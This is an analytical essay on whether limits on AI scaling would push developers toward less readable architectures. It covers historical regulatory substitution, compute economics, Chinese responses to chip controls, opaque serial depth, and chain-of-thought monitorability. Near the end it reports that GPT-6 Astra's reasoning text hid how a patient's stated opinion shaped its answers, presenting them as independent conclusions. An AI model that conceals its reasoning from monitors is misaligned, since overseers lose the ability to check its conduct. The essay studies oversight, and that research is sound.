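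International scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Countries had to revise the Montreal Protocol several times to get this far. The treaty also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Only a few companies made most CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling the replacements. Scientists can also detect forbidden gases in the air. They discovered unexpected emissions of CFC-11 in 2018 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. No comparable instrument could detect an undeclared AI system running on ordinary computers.

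### Battleships, cruisers and carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an expensive race to build battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted limits on their total battleship tonnage and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no new battleships for ten years. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies responded by building cruisers of the maximum size. Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree to limit their total cruiser tonnage until 1930.

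The treaty also influenced the development of aircraft carriers by letting each country convert two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Both the United States and Japan did so. Carriers later proved more powerful than battleships, most famously at Midway in 1942. The treaty limited their size and total tonnage from the start, so they were not an unforeseen loophole. Their rise also depended on better aircraft, which navies would have wanted anyway. The treaty may have hastened the shift to carriers by giving navies large hulls to experiment with.

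The five powers still saved a great deal of money on battleships for over a decade. Japan left the system at the end of 1936, so the cruiser race alone did not end the treaty. The cruisers are the more useful comparison for AI, because a limit on the largest models could lead developers to build many familiar systems just below it.

### What separates good substitutes from bad ones?

Three factors might explain why the results varied: whether the rule restricted a specific technology or a type of harm, whether a substitute was already available, and whether anyone screened substitutes for safety.

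| Case | What the rule named | Was a substitute ready? | Were substitutes screened? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | One chemical | Yes | Little at first | BPF about as oestrogenic, BPS less so |
| Synthetic cannabinoids | Listed compounds | Yes, many | No | Some much stronger drugs |
| EU crops | Methods without a long safety record | Yes | Not under the GMO directive | Research stopped, shrank or moved abroad |
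| US crops | Use of plant pests | Yes | Not by the USDA for plant-pest risk | More gene guns and gene editing, no known extra harm |
| Stem cells | Federal money for new cell lines | No | No special screen | A temporary fall, then an alternative from Japan |
| Ozone | Listed chemicals | Partly | Yes, mainly for ozone | Ozone recovering, warming addressed later |
| Warships | Ship types and sizes | Yes | No | A cruiser race and some early carriers |

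All of these rules named a thing to restrict, even when they were meant to prevent a harm, so the cases cannot show how a rule that named only a harm would have performed. They do suggest that it matters whether the harm can be separated from the function. Chlorine made CFCs destructive, but a refrigerator works without it, so chemists could remove the harm and keep the function. A stronger drug, however, gives its users more of the effect they want and more of the danger. Highly capable AI is closer to the drug, because the abilities that make a system valuable are often those that make it dangerous. Readability is a more promising thing to regulate, because a developer may be able to keep it or give it up without changing what the system can do.

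A ready substitute makes a quick switch more likely but has little to do with whether the switch is safe. Manufacturers could adopt both BPS and HCFCs with modest changes, but only HCFCs were a clear improvement. When no substitute was ready, as with stem cells, researchers mostly found ways to continue their existing work. This is another reason to expect that a restriction would push researchers toward latent reasoning before brain-like AI.

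Screening has the best record, although the evidence comes mainly from one treaty. Scientific panels regularly reviewed the Montreal Protocol, and governments amended it when they learned more. In the United States, a 1990 law also made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assess replacements before companies could sell them. But the agency accepted HFCs in the 1990s, when its main concern was ozone. It later tried to force companies off them, but a federal court ruled in 2017 that it could not use this law to make companies that had already switched to HFCs replace them. Anyone screening new AI architectures would face the same difficulty if a fault in one became known only after the industry had adopted it.

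None of these cases involved anything that spreads as easily as software. American chip controls restrict AI development directly, so how Chinese laboratories have responded to them is more relevant evidence than any of the older cases.

### Famous backfires and forgotten successes

Restrictions that backfire get more attention than those that don't, so a list of well-known cases will overstate how often restrictions backfire. For instance, titanium dioxide, a far less toxic pigment, largely replaced white lead in house paint, but hardly anyone mentions this as an example of substitution. Suppose 10 of 100 restrictions backfire, and writers discuss 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Readers would hear of eight backfires and nine other cases, and would conclude that restrictions backfire almost half the time, when the true rate is 10%.

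There is also an error in the other direction, because a harmful substitute counts as a success until somebody looks for the harm. BPS, for example, was in wide use before most of the research on its hormonal effects appeared. Nobody knows how large either error is, which is a reason to trust reviews that count every test, such as those on crime displacement, more than a list of memorable cases.

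Restrictions that displaced almost nothing are even easier to overlook. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning human beings. No one has since produced a verified human clone, and no comparable technology has taken its place. The technique was dangerous and also unreliable, with only one lamb, Dolly, born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Few people wanted a clone, and infertile couples could use alternatives such as donated eggs or sperm. In some countries scientists could still clone human embryos for research, so the ban on births did little to limit their work.

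The danger and the lack of demand might have been enough to prevent human cloning even without the bans. An international ban on blinding laser weapons, agreed in 1995, had a similar advantage, because few armed forces had come to depend on such weapons and the treaty still let them use lasers for aiming and for dazzling people temporarily. A ban on highly capable AI would be harder to keep, because companies have already invested enormous sums in building it and more than a billion people use existing systems.

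## Does scarce computing power push researchers toward new architectures?

Byrnes argues against a pause on the assumption that limits on scaling speed up algorithmic research. That requires researchers to make progress without the computing power they lose. Economists have used AI companies' spending to try to measure how far they can do so. China offers a rough practical test, because its developers have worked under American controls on advanced chips since October 2022.

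### Can researchers do without computing power?

AI research needs people and computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution (σ), which Acemoglu and colleagues applied to clean and dirty energy, describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is well above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it by hiring more researchers, who design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers add little because they have to wait for chips.

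Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing research could improve themselves very quickly without more chips, but the same number matters for a cap. If companies keep the cost of research as low as they can, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

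where K is the computing power a company uses for research, H is its number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and σ measures how strongly companies responded. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power leads a company to use about 28% more computing power per employee.

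They then changed one assumption, allowing that an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is supposed to improve, which kept growing. They replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power of its training runs. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all.

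The table shows how much the result depends on which estimate is right. It assumes that people and computing power count equally and that the number of researchers stays the same.

| Research computing power after a rule | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | Research effort if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 231% | 100% |
| Half as much | 73% | 50% |
| A tenth | 46% | 10% |
| A hundredth | 35% | 1% |

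The estimates conflict because computing power became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought much more computing power as its price fell, as they would if it could replace people. But experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as if they had no alternative.

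The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so they concede that the low estimate "could be badly wrong." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats a shortage of computing power for experiments as only a possible bottleneck.

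At either estimate of σ, a company with the same staff and fewer chips does less research. A rule would speed up research only if it freed chips for experiments, as a cap on the size of training runs might. If research uses a third as much computing power as training, a company that gave up large training runs and used all its chips for experiments would have four times as much computing power for research. That could more than double its research effort, or add nothing if the researchers already had all the experiments they could handle. The company would also have to keep paying for chips that no longer produced better models to sell. Export controls take chips away from both training and experiments, so Byrnes's premise is more plausible for the pause on giant training runs that he was discussing than for a limit on hardware.

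### Which ideas need scale?

Even researchers with plenty of chips for experiments might find fewer useful ideas under a cap if the best ideas help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that many ideas fit this description. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much computing power each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency by a factor of less than 10. The total stayed below 100 even when they included other papers' estimates for the improvements they could not test.

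Much of the missing progress seems to come from changes that save more computing power as models grow. The most important was the move from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory) to transformers. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy score and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, gives a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by learning to balance model size against the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

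That is a long extrapolation, since no model in the experiments had more than 30 million weights. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become central. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) instead emphasises that some improvements help at any scale, and points to DeepSeek-V3 as proof that developers with restricted hardware can get close to the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues also found such improvements, but only small ones.

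If the extrapolation is roughly right, a cap would slow algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. It would also make good ideas harder to recognise. A method that looks ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing one, could be the best at large scale, and researchers under a cap might never find out.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less confident that caps would slow research. Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the experiments that introduced them. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computing power used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments that introduced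 the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs, which is 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a training run.

Barnett counts every innovation once, whether it cut the computing power needed by 5% or by a factor of 100, while Gundlach and colleagues weight innovations by how much they saved. The transformer is consistent with both analyses, since it took little computing power to invent and became most valuable in large models. A cap on computing power might therefore leave people able to discover a similar successor but remove much of the reward for it. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI needs little computing power to become dangerous, though, a cap would not reduce the reward for developing it.

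Barnett's figures probably understate what research needs, because papers seldom report failed experiments, and companies often test an idea again at a much larger scale before using it. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computing power, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time. But the figures come from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Barnett thinks researchers would use computing power more sparingly under a strong cap, and might turn to ideas that need little of it to develop and suit small training runs.

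### What did Chinese developers change?

Chinese developers have had to economise on computing power for several years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with an early version of the American export rules.

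Several of the best-known Chinese designs reduce the computation or memory a model needs. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek also changed attention. An ordinary transformer stores a record of every earlier token, which fills the chip's memory when a text is long. DeepSeek-V2 stored a compressed version of that record, and a later model added sparse attention, in which a quick scoring step selects the earlier tokens for full comparison.

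Moonshot AI and Alibaba went further and replaced most of their attention layers with linear attention. Their designs build on Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory S at each token by the rule

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ.

The vector k works like a label for the information v. The part in brackets erases some of what the memory already held under that label, and the last term writes in the new information. β sets how completely the new information replaces the old, and α, a number between 0 and 1, makes everything older fade. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates.

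Moonshot tested several mixtures, using the same number of operations for each. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that three of the new layers for every attention layer worked best, with equal numbers close behind. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both use the three-to-one ratio. K3 is a large model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights and its release date as 16 July 2026.

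The developers mostly give commercial reasons for these changes. DeepSeek's 2024 report on V2 said the model cost 42.5% less to train than its predecessor and needed 93.3% less memory for its record of earlier tokens. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) emphasized the computation that long texts require, and reported up to six times the speed at a million tokens. Any company would want such savings even without a chip shortage.

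The effect of the controls is easier to see in DeepSeek's engineering. The company's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted version. DeepSeek therefore avoided splitting single layers across several chips during training, which needs fast links. The controls changed how DeepSeek spread its calculations over the hardware, which has no obvious effect on how easily people can interpret the model.

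None of these designs requires a model to stop reasoning in words. R1, which DeepSeek trained on restricted chips, wrote out long chains of thought that any user could read, while OpenAI was hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model. But K3's linear-attention layers make it harder to trace which earlier tokens the model used.

### Did the chip controls cause these changes?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a response to the controls in software projects and research papers. They counted how often people copied projects related to language models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy decisions. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American series.

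That difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Jin and colleagues did not know where most programmers were, so they inferred location from the time of day, counting everything up to the hour beginning at 17:00 as Chinese. GitHub records times in UTC, so the Chinese series would also include most of the working day in India and Europe. One of the four decisions was the CHIPS and Science Act, which is best known for subsidising American chip-making. People who copy a project may only want to use it, so the result reflects the popularity of open models more than the direction of research.

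Jin and colleagues' evidence on papers is more relevant. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for terms connected with saving computing power or memory, such as compression and efficient training. After the controls of October 2022, the number of Chinese contributions on these topics rose relative to the American number. But they compared counts rather than shares of each country's AI research, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly. If China's output of AI papers grew from 1,000 to 2,000 and a tenth of them always concerned efficiency, the number of efficiency papers would double even though Chinese researchers were no more interested in the subject. The data also begin in 2022, so they cover only three quarters before the controls, which is little time to show whether the rise had already started.

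Most of this work would be compatible with today's paradigm even if the controls caused all of it. The search terms include quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, and low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. Researchers routinely apply both to ordinary transformers. Jin and colleagues did not measure how many researchers moved to other architectures or whether the resulting systems were harder to interpret.

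Companies with plenty of chips have also adopted many of the same designs, so it is difficult to attribute them to the controls. Google researchers led by Noam Shazeer brought mixtures of experts to large language models in 2017, and Google later used the method in Gemini 1.5. Gated DeltaNet comes from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, which presumably has enough of its own chips. NVIDIA and IBM have both released models that mix attention with state-space layers. Scarcity may still have made Chinese companies adopt these ideas sooner or develop them further.

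The controls also had gaps. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips, and that better software let them train strong models on the weaker chips that the rules allowed. Tencent, for example, had used NVIDIA's restricted A100 in its research. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. Their experience therefore shows how developers respond to a partial shortage. They mostly stayed with language models and made them cheaper, as one would expect from the economics of close substitutes.

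A worldwide cap could have a different effect, because nobody would be ahead. Chinese developers could see from American models that scaling worked and aim for the same result at lower cost. If everyone had to stop at the same size, improving the efficiency of known designs would still be worthwhile, but a company that wanted a large lead would have more reason to take a risk on an unfamiliar one.

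### Different chips favour different ideas

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but deep networks became dominant only after people discovered that GPUs, designed for video games, were good at the arithmetic involved. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in images, and that a year later another project did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

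Hooker's argument implies that chip controls could change the direction of research in a way that a limit on operations could not. If developers lose access to GPUs and the replacement chips are good at something else, other ideas may start to succeed. But Chinese companies have mostly replaced NVIDIA's chips with similar ones. Huawei's Ascend chips also specialise in multiplying large matrices, so they suit much the same models. DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash language model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026).

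SpikingBrain, a pair of Chinese language models whose units imitate the brief pulses of nerve cells, looks like an exception. Its developers trained it on hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese company. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents the project partly as evidence that large models can be trained efficiently without NVIDIA hardware. The smaller model has 7 billion weights and uses linear attention throughout. The larger has 76 billion and combines several kinds of attention with a mixture of experts.

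SpikingBrain is much closer to the dominant paradigm than its name suggests. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes the original SpikingBrain's training process as a conversion method compatible with existing language models. Because the developers started from a finished model, they could match many open transformers with less than 2% of the usual training data. The result still predicts text one token at a time and doesn't learn from experience as a brain does, so it has little in common with the brain-like reinforcement learning that worries Byrnes.

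The hardware, MetaX GPUs, was also fairly conventional. *SpikingBrain2.0* describes the smaller original model's energy saving of more than 40-fold as theoretical. Spiking networks save energy when a chip can skip inactive units, which GPUs generally do badly. Neuromorphic chips could achieve more of this saving, so restricting GPUs but not neuromorphic hardware might give spiking networks an advantage they do not have on MetaX chips. Chinese interest in neuromorphic hardware also predates the controls. Tsinghua University unveiled Tianjic, a chip that can run both spiking and ordinary networks, in 2019.

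SpikingBrain shows that converting a standard model into an unusual one takes little computing power, because developers don't have to repeat the pretraining. Even a laboratory with few chips can therefore easily make a modest departure from the transformer. Such a conversion would be more worrying if it produced a latent reasoner like Coconut.

Whether scarcity encourages latent reasoning depends on what is scarce. Looped transformers save memory but not operations. *Does the Mixer Matter?* cites a comparison in which looping improved on an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but closed only 34–50% of the gap to a larger ordinary model that used the same number of operations. A developer with a fixed number of operations would have done better to train the larger model, but a shortage of memory could make the looped model the better choice. A shortage of chips for running finished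 models would instead favour Coconut's method, which takes fewer steps.

### Research that continues under a limit

AI systems are now good enough at research to change how much a shortage of computing power matters. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI systems could choose experiments well, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours.

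Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. The standard for each problem was the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert attempt needed 23 hours of chip time to reach some score, the model would need about 10. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

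This is direct evidence that good judgment can replace some computing power, at least in small experiments. Forty hours at the H100's peak 16-bit speed is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, around a seventieth of MIRI's approval threshold. A cap on large runs would still allow such experiments. Existing AI assistants, which Byrnes discounted in 2023, strengthen his argument that research could continue without scaling.

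They give less support to his claim that the research would lead to a new paradigm. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models fixed problems, so they did not test whether an AI can pick a promising new direction. They also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, and a search for a new paradigm may offer neither. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing power they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficient experiments are also as useful for improving transformers as for replacing them.

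In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

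*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The group also forecast that Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. The comparison favours the waiting period, which would apply repeatedly, while the training delay happens once. Both numbers come from the group's own model of AI progress, not from observation.

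Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the six weeks to look for a new paradigm. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, summarising Amodei's essay, wrote that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Another wondered whether the delay was an ordinary gap between training runs. A company that chooses to wait for safety reasons has an obvious reason to move people into safety work, but a company barred by law from scaling might move them to whatever research the law still allowed.

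## Are AI systems becoming harder to read without any restriction?

A law that pushed researchers toward less readable AI systems would do little extra harm if they would have moved that way anyway. Measuring its effect therefore requires comparing what companies build under the law with what they would build without it, rather than with today's models. Researchers can track changes in readability in three main ways. They can calculate how much a design could compute without writing anything, test what an observer learns from a model's chain of thought, or measure what a model can do without a chain of thought.

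### How much can a model compute without writing?

Within a transformer, information only moves upward through the layers. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write a token and read it again, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this observation to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without passing through something people can read.

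The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, treat a model as a circuit of simple operations that each take at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations in its longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Most of a transformer's work consists of such sums, so its depth grows slowly as its layers get wider or the text it processes gets longer, but in direct proportion to the number of layers.

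Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is probably impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth instead. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user's judgment. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed a specific standard in September 2026, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set it out at greater length in November. A model's text counts as a readable checkpoint if three conditions hold:

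- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand.
- Its developer has not added new symbols or vectors to what the model can output there.
- Its developer has not changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify a model under this standard, even if the model's reasoning becomes garbled. This weakness is deliberate, so that a developer can work out the depth of a design before training the model.

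For a standard transformer, Redwood's approximation is

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and S is the context length in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. Consider a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model's depth is 5,160. Its depth would be 20,640 if it looped through all its layers four times before each token, and 5.16 million if it fed its hidden state back to itself 1,000 times without writing anything.

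The figures from Google DeepMind and Redwood are not comparable, because Redwood's circuits allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers and so can merge steps that Google DeepMind counts separately. Redwood's bound for the smallest of those four Gemma models is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's.

### Where do other designs fall on this scale?

| Design | Depth in the worked example |
|---|---|
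| Standard transformer | 5,160 |
| Text diffusion that passes only tokens between steps | About the depth of one pass |
| Mamba and DeltaNet | Moderately higher than a transformer |
| Transformer looped four times | 20,640 |
| Coconut-style reasoning, 1,000 steps | 5.16 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, whole context | About 676 million |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, looping a model four times increases depth as much as about seven years of ordinary growth, and 1,000 latent steps increase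 it as much as more than thirty years.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a formula for recurrent networks in general in which depth grows with every token. Mamba, a well-known state-space model, also carries a hidden memory from each token to the next, but its depth can grow much more slowly because its update is linear in the memory. Two successive updates of this kind combine into a single update of the same form, so a circuit can merge 131,072 of them in 17 rounds instead of working through them one at a time. DeltaNets, the family to which Kimi K3's linear-attention layers belong, allow a similar but somewhat less efficient shortcut. Sheffield and colleagues find K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

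Only some of the designs that Chinese developers adopted to save computing power make models deeper. K3's linear attention adds depth, but a mixture of experts seems to reduce it. Google's automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion weights per token, and 11,268 for an ordinary Gemma model of about the same active size. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers because its developers could add experts instead of layers.

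How readable a text diffusion model is depends heavily on what it passes between steps. If it passes only tokens, people can read every intermediate draft, and the depth is that of a single pass. Both groups still doubt that such drafts would explain a model's reasoning as well as a chain of thought does, because many words change at once. Other diffusion models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, also pass vectors between steps and are much deeper.

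Coconut is the standard example of a design with high opaque serial depth, but the model itself was small. It was built on GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens, so its depth is 12 × 67 = 804. Even ten latent steps would raise that only to 8,040, which is below the depth of the deepest open models that reason in text. Its test results were also mixed, so the worry is about a much larger version that reasons for much longer.

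The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, carries a continuous internal state from token to token alongside its text, according to Sheffield and colleagues. It could write an ordinary chain of thought while doing other reasoning in a channel that nobody can read. If every token took the state through all 60 layers of the example model, a full context would have a depth of 131,072 × 5,160, or about 676 million.

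### What depth leaves out

Opaque serial depth measures what a design makes possible rather than what a trained model does. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a routine that rescales 16 numbers at a time accounts for 12,200 steps of depth, although it has no learned weights and could not carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues accept this as a flaw in their definition. The measure also leaves out how much computation a model does in parallel, so it would not detect a group of deep models switching from communicating in English to exchanging internal vectors.

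Nobody knows how low depth must be to give much reassurance, either. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked experts on circuit complexity about this. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), they had so far agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. That weakens any argument that a model is safe because it is not much deeper than its predecessors.

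### What can an observer learn from the text?

Monitorability tests examine the finished model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of them, in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
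- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether a program meets its goal by cheating.

The score, g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), is the product of two rates: how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and how often it correctly reports that the property is absent. A monitor that detects the property in 80% of the cases where it is present and correctly reports its absence in 90% of the others would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flagged every case would score zero.

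*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, found that monitorability generally improves as models write longer chains of thought, and that monitors that can read this text do substantially better than those that see only a model's actions. Actions alone often show that something went wrong but not whether the model intended it. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the outside models tested. OpenAI has released some of the tests so that other developers can report their own scores, but left out those that depend on private data.

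These scores depend on the choice of tasks and on the skill of the monitor. OpenAI found that several differences between two of its models came from the monitor's mistakes or from disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Developers also need a trained model to run these tests, whereas they can use a depth calculation to identify designs to avoid before training.

The third measure is the no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time when it has to answer without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) put the figure for OpenAI's Astra between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few failures to estimate a limit from. UK AISI's estimate, based only on mathematics,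 was 30 minutes.

This is closest to what people worry about, since it shows how much thinking a model could do without leaving a record. But it doesn't show how often a model leaves out its reasoning when it is free to write. A model that could do half an hour of unwritten work might still write down most of its reasoning.

### Why were researchers worried before Astra?

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations published a joint warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. A transformer needs the text as working memory for hard tasks, and it may also tend to write out its reasoning on easier ones. The first reason is more reliable, because training can remove the tendency without reducing the model's ability.

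Neither reason guarantees that a model will write down all of its reasoning. On a hard task, it might write down some and leave out the part that matters. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledged that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI with important work.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" lists four ways a model's chain of thought could become harder to monitor. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary English, because training rewards the right answer whether or not anybody can follow the steps. Developers could train the chain of thought directly, for example to be shorter or more polite, and make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Training the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the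 answers and the chain of thought. Developers could also adopt architectures that reason without words.

Only the last of these involves a change of architecture, so the others can happen to an ordinary transformer. All of them can happen without a law. The UK AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) examines more broadly how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Sheffield and colleagues cite it for the point that some changes of architecture could make chains of thought much less useful for monitoring.

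### What happened with GPT-6 Astra?

Astra is the clearest case so far of a leading model becoming harder to read. OpenAI's system card of September 2026 compared how much Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, revealed to a monitor that read only their chains of thought. Astra revealed less at most chain-of-thought lengths, and it scored lower on almost every test when both models ran at medium reasoning effort.

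Most of the difference came from how little Astra wrote. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or almost empty, and frequently lacked the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the difference disappeared on several tests but not all. On one set of health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought presented those answers as independent conclusions.

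Astra's actions and final answers, however, gave a monitor more information than Sol's did. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But a monitor that could see everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Astra also behaved better than Sol on OpenAI's other tests, so a less readable model does not necessarily behave worse, but it is harder to confirm that its good behaviour is genuine.

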